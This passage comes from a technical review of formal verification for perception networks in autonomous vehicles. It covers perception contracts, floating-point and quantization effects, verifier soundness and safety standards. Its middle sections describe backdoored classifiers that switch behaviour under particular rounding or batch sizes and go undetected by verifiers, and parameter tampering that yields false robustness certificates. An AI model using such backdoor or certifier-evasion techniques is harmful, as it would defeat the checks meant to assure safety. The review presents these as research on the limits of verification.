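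This range covers only the average rate in the bin, but the detector may do better at the near end than at the far end. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data and measure how much it rises across the bin. If the curve rises by 9 percentage points, they widen the range by 9 points on each side, to between 67% and 93%. PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest chance of safety for any detection rates within these ranges. The theorem states that, with the chosen confidence, the real system's chance of safety lies between these two values.

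They tested this in CARLA, using a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a version of YOLO11 that classifies whole images. To measure detection rates, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at 6 m/s and collected 181,000 images. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 m/s. The car crashed 330 times, which puts the true chance of a crash between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The method's range included the true value for every bin width they tried. The range from an earlier method that used a single rate per bin never included it, and the version without the extra widening included it only for narrow bins.

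The guarantee is a reliable estimate for a system that crashes in two out of three runs. It is still useful, because the earlier method would have given a carmaker the wrong figure. However, the theorem assumes that the fitted curve captures all the variation within each bin, and Cleaveland and colleagues say only that this largely held in their tests. The confidence calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but each approach contributed about 360 images, recorded roughly ten times a second, so the ranges may be too narrow.

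### When the light changes

A single confusion matrix can also hide large differences between conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. It put the heading in the correct one of three classes for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The researchers built a separate matrix for each condition and calculated the chance that the aircraft would end up more than 8 metres from the centre line or point more than 35 degrees away from it. The table gives the results for two stretches of 20 steps each, assuming a chance of at least 90% that the aircraft starts near the centre line and roughly parallel to it.

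| Light in the first and second stretch | Highest chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

An engineer with only the last figure would conclude that the system is unsafe everywhere, when it performs far better in daylight.

Watson and colleagues also bound the risk of a journey whose conditions nobody knows in advance. They look for a condition on the vehicle's likely positions that holds at the start of a stretch and again at its end, provided no error has occurred. If the chance of an error in one stretch is then at most ε, whatever the light, the chance over k stretches is at most

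1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright stretches, an ε of 0.01 limits the risk over ten stretches to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, ε is 0.306 and the limit rises to 97%, which provides almost no assurance.

The rule is sound, but the paper's example of it sets ε too low. The example system has two ordinary states, with error chances of 0.2 and 0.1, and neither may have more than 70% of the probability at the start. The paper gives ε as 0.15, but a start with 70% of the probability in the riskier state has an error chance of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17.

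The second case study was a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with 21 lidar readings. The upper limit on its chance of an error was 6.9% over four right turns in a row, 33.8% over four left turns in a row, and zero over any distance of straight track. The car always had correct information about which kind of track it was on, and the model represented its position on a coarse grid. Watson and colleagues warn readers not to take the high error probabilities at face value. They also use single error rates without confidence ranges, one of the shortcuts that failed in the braking study.

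A vehicle may also meet conditions for which nobody has built a matrix. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original proof and uses data from the new environment to calculate how likely it is that the error rates there still fall within the ranges the proof assumed. The result might be 90% confidence that the system is safe in at least 95% of runs. The paper calculates this confidence for each state and recommends using the median, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But the median can be high even if the model is wrong for almost half of the states, and those could be the ones closest to a collision. The paper's theorem covers only the most cautious version of the method. The paper tests the method on a made-up navigation task and on a standard exercise in which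 a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, with no roads or traffic.

### Acting on the worst state an estimate allows

A car can't directly use a contract as an alarm while driving, because it doesn't know its true position. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead use the contract to find the true states that could have produced each estimate, and let the controller act as if the riskiest of them were real. Suppose the detector reports that the car ahead is 30 metres away, and in recorded data this reading occurred at true distances between 22 and 33 metres. The controller then acts as if the distance were 22 metres. Unlike a separate lidar check that stops the car, this method keeps the learned detector in use.

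The corrected system provably stays safe if three conditions hold. The controller must be safe when it receives perfect information, and the true state must always be among the states considered. The risk measure must also rank states so that any action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe.

The tests combined lane keeping and cruise control in CARLA, using a small YOLOv8 model to detect the car ahead and the LaneNet network to detect the lane. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect information, all 54 ended safely. With the real networks, the nine scenarios in clear weather ended safely, but the 45 with varying degrees of fog and rain ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average.

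In the other 12 scenarios, the true state at some point lay outside the set of states considered. Another network, trained on 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving, produces that set. The set included the true state in 91.2% of the test data, but the theorem requires 100%. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the set from data will have this problem.

The condition on risk is also doubtful for steering. It is plausible for braking, because braking hard enough for a car 22 metres ahead is also enough for one 30 metres ahead. But suppose the estimate is so uncertain that the vehicle could be at either edge of its lane. Steering right is safe at the left edge but takes the vehicle out of the lane at the right edge, although it is equally far from the centre in both cases. The theorem doesn't apply to such an estimate, even if the set includes the true state.

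### From a robustness certificate to a contract

A proof of local robustness can supply part of a contract. Let x₀ be a photograph taken at a known offset s, and x any image in the perturbation set around it. Then

|F(x) − s| ≤ |F(x) − F(x₀)| + |F(x₀) − s|

The first term on the right is how far the perturbation can move the estimate, which a network verifier can bound. The second is the error on the original photograph, which engineers can measure. If these are 0.10 and 0.20 metres, the error is at most 0.30 metres for every image in the set. This is below the lane-keeping contract's limit of 0.45 metres, so the contract holds for the whole set.

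The contract has to hold along the whole road, but proofs for ten thousand labelled photographs would cover only a small region around each, with nothing proved between them. The certificate is more useful against attackers. If tests show that errors on unaltered images stay below 0.35 metres, and a verifier proves that an attacker can add at most 0.10 metres to any of those errors, the total stays within the contract. The 0.35-metre figure is still statistical, and the verifier would have to bound the attacker's influence on images that the car has yet to record.

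*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* connects a robustness certificate for a neural network to adaptive control of a vehicle. The network predicts a property of the vehicle's dynamics that doesn't change over time, such as the slipperiness of the road over a short stretch. The certificate bounds the values the network could predict under attack, and a robust controller then has to work for all of them. This gives a guarantee from the pixels to the vehicle's motion, but it covers only the effect of the attack, not errors the network makes on the unaltered image.

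Mitra and colleagues describe two other attempts to build contracts from network proofs. A 2018 white paper grouped inputs on which a network behaves predictably, proved a property for each group, and combined these properties into a contract. The contract holds, but it may be too weak to ensure the vehicle's safety. In the other approach, an engineer writes the contract first and then verifies that the network meets it. It is difficult to find a contract that is strong enough for safety and simple enough for the tools to verify.

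### From a system requirement to a module requirement

Engineers can also work backwards from the crash they want to prevent. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. It needs about 20 metres to stop. If a stationary pedestrian first becomes visible to the camera at 30 metres, the car travels 10 metres before it has to react and records about eight images on the way. The detector has to find the pedestrian in at least one of them, which is much easier than keeping the box in every frame. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the car needs 31 metres to stop, so even detecting the pedestrian at 30 metres would be too late.

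Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, propose requirements of this form. An analysis of possible crashes determines what the vehicle has to perceive in each situation, at what range, how quickly and with how much uncertainty. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) deals with suppliers who don't know which planner the carmaker will use. It assumes only the minimum behaviour of any acceptable planner, and counts an object as relevant if that behaviour requires the car to react to it. A supplier testing a detector could then ignore misses of irrelevant objects.

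Software can do some of the derivation. The tool Pacti takes a contract for the whole system and one for the controller, and calculates what perception has to deliver. Because perfect perception is unrealistic, the user can ask for a minimum probability of success instead, and Pacti returns a requirement on the confusion matrix. Another method, which researchers applied to the aircraft-taxiing system, starts by assuming that perception may return anything, and calculates the weakest condition on its outputs that keeps the system safe. Researchers can use this condition to train and test the network, or to monitor it in operation if they rewrite the condition to refer only to the network's estimates.

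Carmakers and suppliers find it difficult to derive perception requirements from the vehicle's requirements. In interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), people who develop perception for driving automation said they had trouble specifying requirements in advance and breaking them down, and often relied on example scenarios instead. Salay and colleagues offer a template for the argument that links the vehicle's requirements to the detector's performance, and work through a detailed case study with the supplier DENSO.

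Even a perfectly derived requirement has the problem that Mitra and colleagues point out. "Report a stationary pedestrian between 30 and 20 metres away at least once" is another perception contract, because it describes pedestrians and distances. A network verifier can prove it only with a model of every image that such a pedestrian could produce. Derived requirements have therefore mainly guided training and testing. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewards a perception network during training when the simulated car obeys formal safety rules. It reports safer driving in CARLA but proves nothing about the trained network.

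Derived requirements can also direct the search for failures. Mitra and colleagues describe a program that replaces the network with a simple approximation and calculates in which situations a wrong answer would make a safe outcome unsafe. It then looks for misleading images only in those situations. This method found failures in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters, far more than the detectors for which anyone has proved that a box stays in place.

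## From a verified model to the module in a vehicle

A network verifier reads a file of layers and parameters and treats the network as a function on exact real numbers. The vehicle runs the network as compiled code on a particular chip, using rounded numbers and images that other software has already processed. The supplier may also replace the network in any software update. Any of these differences can mean that a correct proof no longer applies to the network in the vehicle.

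### Rounding

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of digits. Single precision, the usual format for training, keeps 24 binary digits, so it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. The order of a sum then matters:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Graphics processors add thousands of products in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of images in a batch. Two machines running the same network can therefore compute slightly different scores for the same image.

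This is why some counterexamples in the 2025 verification competition worked on one machine and failed on another. Whether the property holds for a network this close to the limit depends on the machine. When Kaulen and colleagues switched from strict to tolerant scoring, they counted 58 answers as wrong instead of 7, excluding those from the unsound tool SobolBox.

An engineer can avoid such borderline cases by proving a larger margin than correct classification requires. If rounding can move each score by at most e, it can move the margin between two scores by at most 2e, so a proven margin above 2e guarantees that the chip ranks the two scores in the same order. The difficulty is finding an e that holds for every image in the perturbation set.

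Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant L. The usual check requires the margin to exceed L·ε for image changes of length ε. Murray's check adds a term R for the effect of rounding:

margin > L·ε + R

To see whether the extra term matters, Murray looked for false certificates from an existing certifier that ignores rounding in the network. The three networks classify handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs.

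| Number format of the network | Length of the changes at which Murray found false certificates |
|---|---|
| Double precision (64 bits) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

Researchers normally test these networks with changes of length 0.141 to 0.3. At those lengths, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificate in single precision. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an honestly trained network in that format. Half precision leaves a smaller margin, since 9 × 10⁻³ is about a sixteenth of 0.141.

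Someone who can alter the parameters can make rounding matter much more. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision, rounding such large numbers removes the small digits that decide the label. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those approvals were false. For the small photographs, a similar change made at least 370 of the approvals (7.9%) false.

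Murray's check rejects all the certificates that these attacks disproved, but it covers only fully connected networks, and most camera networks use convolutions. Murray proved the theory behind the check in the Rocq proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding to trigger hidden behavior in a digit classifier. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the ones above, and made the rest of the network give wrong answers when rounding changed the sum. On a graphics processor, one version had 98.11% accuracy with ten images per batch and 0.11% with one image per batch. A network like this would pass an assessor's tests in batches of ten but fail in a car that processed frames one at a time.

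They then gave five such networks to ten verifier configurations, including relatives of α,β-CROWN. None detected the switch that responds to precision, or the hardest of the three that respond to the order of addition. That last switch never triggered in the eight environments they tried, so its danger remains theoretical. The attack also requires a dishonest supplier or a compromised training process. But suppliers who keep their parameters secret may want to run the proof themselves, and a carmaker would then have no way to look for such a neuron.

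A verifier can still be sound for the deployed network if it models the exact order of operations, precision and rounding used on the vehicle's chip. This requires a chip and software that always add numbers in the same order, and a new proof whenever either changes.

### Quantization and compiled code

To save memory and energy, engineers often quantize a network, rounding its parameters and intermediate values to a small set of evenly spaced levels. With a spacing of 0.02, a parameter of 0.337 becomes 0.34. A weighted sum of 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 could then change by up to 10, because each parameter may be off by 0.01. Floating-point errors are tiny by comparison, so no reasonable safety margin in the original proof will cover quantization, and engineers have to verify the quantized network itself.

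Adding integers is exact as long as the total fits in memory, so the order of addition no longer matters. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as integers with a fixed scale, as a possible way to get proofs that hold in deployment. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) also recommends quantized networks for this reason. But rounding turns each smooth step of the network into a staircase. A verifier can enclose the staircase between two parallel lines, half a level above and below the exact value, but this loosens the bounds at every layer. With very few levels, the problem approaches that of verifying the binarized traffic-sign classifiers.

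A compiler then translates the network into fast code for the chip, merging and reordering operations. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether the compiled network still gives the same labels as the original. They draw random perturbations of an image, run both versions on them, and stop once the evidence shows that the labels differ on at most 0.1% of perturbations, or on clearly more than that. They tested two compilers, TorchInductor and Nvidia's TensorRT. Of 840 combinations of image and compiler, 817 passed, 4 failed and 19 remained undecided.

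Compilation therefore rarely changed a label in these tests. The result is a probabilistic guarantee about random changes near one image, so it can't be used to extend a deterministic proof to the compiled code. The tests would also miss the batch-size switch if both versions ran the same way during testing.

The most direct approach would be to verify the program that the vehicle runs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, written in C, for which the correct answers were known. On average, the tools were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time, even though the largest networks had only 170,000 parameters.

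One of the small programs has a rounding problem that such tools can find but network verifiers miss. It computes x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. In single precision, however, the result is 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger x = 15.000003. Rounding could likewise make a distance estimate fall in the car as an obstacle moves away, despite a proof that it never does, but by too little to affect any planner.

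### Image processing before the network

A proof usually concerns the numbers that enter the network, but the physical disturbance happens earlier. Between the sensor and the network, software reconstructs colours, adjusts brightness, corrects lens distortion and resizes the image. Some of these steps shrink a disturbance and others enlarge it.

Resizing by averaging doesn't amplify changes in sensor values. If no value changes by more than one level, no average does either. But a common sharpening filter multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four neighbours, so a change of one level in all five pixels can change the result by 9 levels. A proof for changes of up to two levels at the network's input would then cover changes of less than a quarter of a level at the sensor.

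A brightness curve can amplify noise in dark areas and reduce it in bright ones. A standard correction for displays scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 and raises them to the power 1/2.2. On a 0-to-255 scale, this turns a sensor change from 0 to 1 into a change from 0 to about 20 in the processed image, while a step from 254 to 255 shrinks to about half a level. Noise in the dark part of a night scene could therefore exceed the limits of every pixel-noise proof for a traffic-sign or runway detector.

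Engineers can add fixed steps such as resizing and sharpening as extra layers before the network, and define the perturbation set in sensor values. Automatic exposure is harder to include because it depends on earlier frames, as is cropping, which depends on other modules such as the map and detector that locate a traffic light. If the vehicle and the laboratory use different resizing software, the network in the vehicle receives slightly different images from those in the proof.

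### Retraining

Retraining changes the parameters, which invalidates the proof even if the design stays the same. The simplest response is to run the verifier again, and researchers have looked for ways to reduce the computation this takes.

In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) keep the case splits from the old branch-and-bound proof. In their worked example, the original proof examined nine cases, four of which the verifier had to split further. For an updated network, their tool IVAN starts from the other five. It also drops splits that helped little, which leaves three cases. The verifier computes new bounds for the new network in every case, so a bad choice of splits can slow verification but can't produce a false proof.

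On classifiers for digits and small photographs, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch. The method suits small updates, such as quantization or light retraining. The updated network must keep the same arrangement of ReLUs, so the method doesn't help a supplier that moves to a new design.

Another idea is to reuse the later part of a proof. Suppose a verifier has shown that all values inside a box T at layer 2, called a template, lead to the correct label. If another problem produces only values inside T at that layer, the verifier can stop there. In a seven-layer network, if 60% of problems match a template at layer 2, this saves 0.6 × 5/7, or 43%, of the computation, minus the computation needed to build and check the templates.

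Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that the share of matches varies widely with the network and its training, and that templates sometimes can't be expected to save time. A template that covers many problems must allow for every ReLU that is unstable in any of them, which may make its bounds too loose to prove anything. Their tool uses templates only when it predicts they will help, and it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method. Templates mainly help when there are many problems about the same image. Retraining changes the parameters of the layers after the template, so the template needs a new proof.

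Retraining can make a verified property false, and faster proofs don't help in that case. If a supplier retrains a robust network on new street scenes without the special training that made it robust, the network might lose much of its certified accuracy. Retraining can also make some specifications outdated. In the Audi study, for example, it could change what the values inside the network represent, so engineers would have to rebuild both the characterizer and the recorded limits.

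### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier is itself a large program, and a bug can make it report that a false property has been proved. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify a few chosen inputs by a very small margin and to withstand attacks everywhere else. This gave them 206 hidden counterexamples for testing verifiers, and the competition based its own test on theirs.

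The test revealed errors in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported all nine properties as proved when they split on ReLUs. The error came from a library that both tools use, which treated the blocks in average pooling as never overlapping and gave wrong bounds when they did. The developers have since fixed it. The bug affected a feature that detector engineers would want to use, since switching to average pooling made a runway detector much easier to verify.

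Agreement between two tools is weak evidence if they share a library. A better safeguard is a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Marabou's two-case argument about the network with two ReLUs is a tiny proof of this kind.

The proof for a larger network lists many more cases, with a set of multipliers for each. The checker multiplies each case's inequalities by these numbers, adds them up and confirms that the result is impossible, such as 0 ≤ −1. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

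Marabou can produce such proofs, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, so rounding could affect the checker too. Researchers have since written a checker that uses exact arithmetic and proved it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification. The new checker is limited to small networks because it doesn't support some basic shortcuts that verifiers use.

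*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) extends Marabou to write proofs in a standard format that existing checkers can read. Over 99% of its proofs passed an independent checker that uses exact arithmetic. PICID gave one wrong answer in the experiments, and the proof showed which steps could have caused it. PICID handles only ReLU networks, and its proofs don't cover the preparation stage, in which it simplifies the network and the property.

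The proofs can also be very long. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens them by 37% to 82% on average and reduces checking time by 30% to 88%.

*TorchLean* (2026) instead proves the verification method itself correct, using the Lean proof assistant. It has a machine-checked proof for interval bounds, the simplest kind. A full version of α,β-CROWN inside Lean, with optimised slopes and branch and bound, is still in progress. α,β-CROWN produces the competition's best results on vision networks, so those results have the weakest independent checks. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* notes that sampling-based guarantees have no comparable proof checking.

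### When perception is no longer a separate module

Some manufacturers have been merging the modules that this research verifies. At a public presentation in 2021, Tesla described a transformer that combines the images from eight cameras into one view from above before the software reports any object. In the 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, the company stated that a single end-to-end network had replaced over 300,000 lines of code for city driving. The same year, Waymo published EMMA, a research model that turns camera images into planned paths, detected objects and road layout.

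A network that merges images from several cameras can still output bounding boxes, so a detector's specification applies, but the many inputs and the use of attention make a proof much harder. If an end-to-end network outputs only a path, engineers can set requirements only for that path, as in the Audi study.

Some companies address this by combining end-to-end training with explicit intermediate outputs. In December 2025, Waymo described a driving model whose parts are trained together but still output objects and road elements, with a separate layer that checks the planned path. In January 2026, Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz presented a car that runs an end-to-end network in parallel with a conventional safety system.

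A proof about an intermediate output constrains the driving only if the part of the system that plans the path uses that output. For example, a network might have one branch that draws boxes around objects and another that plans the path, with both reading the same internal features. Engineers could prove that a pedestrian's box stays in place, yet the planned path might still run through the pedestrian, because the planning branch never reads the box. The boxes would still be useful for explanation and debugging.

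The proof matters again if a safety layer uses the bounding boxes and can stop the car, because it supports the claim that this layer will detect the pedestrian whatever the end-to-end network does. The layer's perception can also be smaller than the main network, since it doesn't have to support smooth driving. Component-level verification therefore has a more plausible future in safety layers than in the main driving network. But the layer must have its own perception. If its boxes come from the main network, the proof has to cover that larger network, and the layer is exposed to the same errors.

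### What vehicle safety standards require

Four documents are most relevant, and none of them requires a manufacturer to prove properties of a neural network.

| Document | Subject | Position on formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems | Suggests it for the software with the highest risk ratings, without rules specific to neural networks |
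| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as a camera blinded by the sun | Doesn't require it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Doesn't require it and leaves the evidence to the manufacturer's safety argument |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous vehicle | Doesn't require it and doesn't prescribe particular techniques |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could prevent the harm. The ratings run from A to D, and D requires the strictest methods. The 2018 edition recommends formal verification for software units rated C or D, as one method among several.

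In workshops reported in *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), Swedish automotive experts confirmed that ISO 26262 is poorly suited to neural networks. The standard calls for inspections of the source code and tests that exercise its structure. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so processing a single photograph can run nearly all of it. Reviewers cannot learn from the code how the network will respond to pedestrians, because that behaviour depends on the parameters.

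A proof of robustness could fill part of this gap as evidence in a safety case under UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800. Besides the verifier's result, an assessor would have to check which number format the proof assumes, whether the perturbation set describes the sensor or the processed image, and whether the network in the car is the one in the proof. If a standard required "formal verification" without settling these points, a proof about the wrong network could satisfy it.

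Borg and colleagues recommended that carmakers learn from aviation, where the regulator has gone further. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a report on how formal methods could help show that a trained network is fit for use in aircraft. In its worked example, a network estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last. Collins also contributed networks for this task to the verification competition, and Kaulen and colleagues describe the networks' properties.

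The three networks take as input a series of sensor measurements, 400 to 800 numbers long, and have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when certain measurements shift. A third requires the estimate to lie in a stated range whenever the inputs lie in stated ranges.

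Engineers can write all three because each input is a physical measurement. If a rising vibration reading means wear, the estimated life shouldn't increase with it. A single pixel has no such meaning, so the aviation example doesn't involve the hardest problem in verifying a camera network. The report is a good model for how a regulator and a supplier can agree on what evidence to produce, but carmakers can't copy its properties directly.

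### Use in industry

No manufacturer or supplier is known to have publicly disclosed that it uses neural-network verification on a perception module in production. Some may use it without announcing it, since companies rarely publish their safety cases. The known work, including that with Audi, Changan, Airbus and Boeing, consists of research and benchmarks.

Automotive suppliers have also supported research on the limits of these proofs. Szász and colleagues thank a project that supports student research on deep learning and autonomous driving, a collaboration between the University of Szeged and Continental's autonomous-driving business in Hungary.
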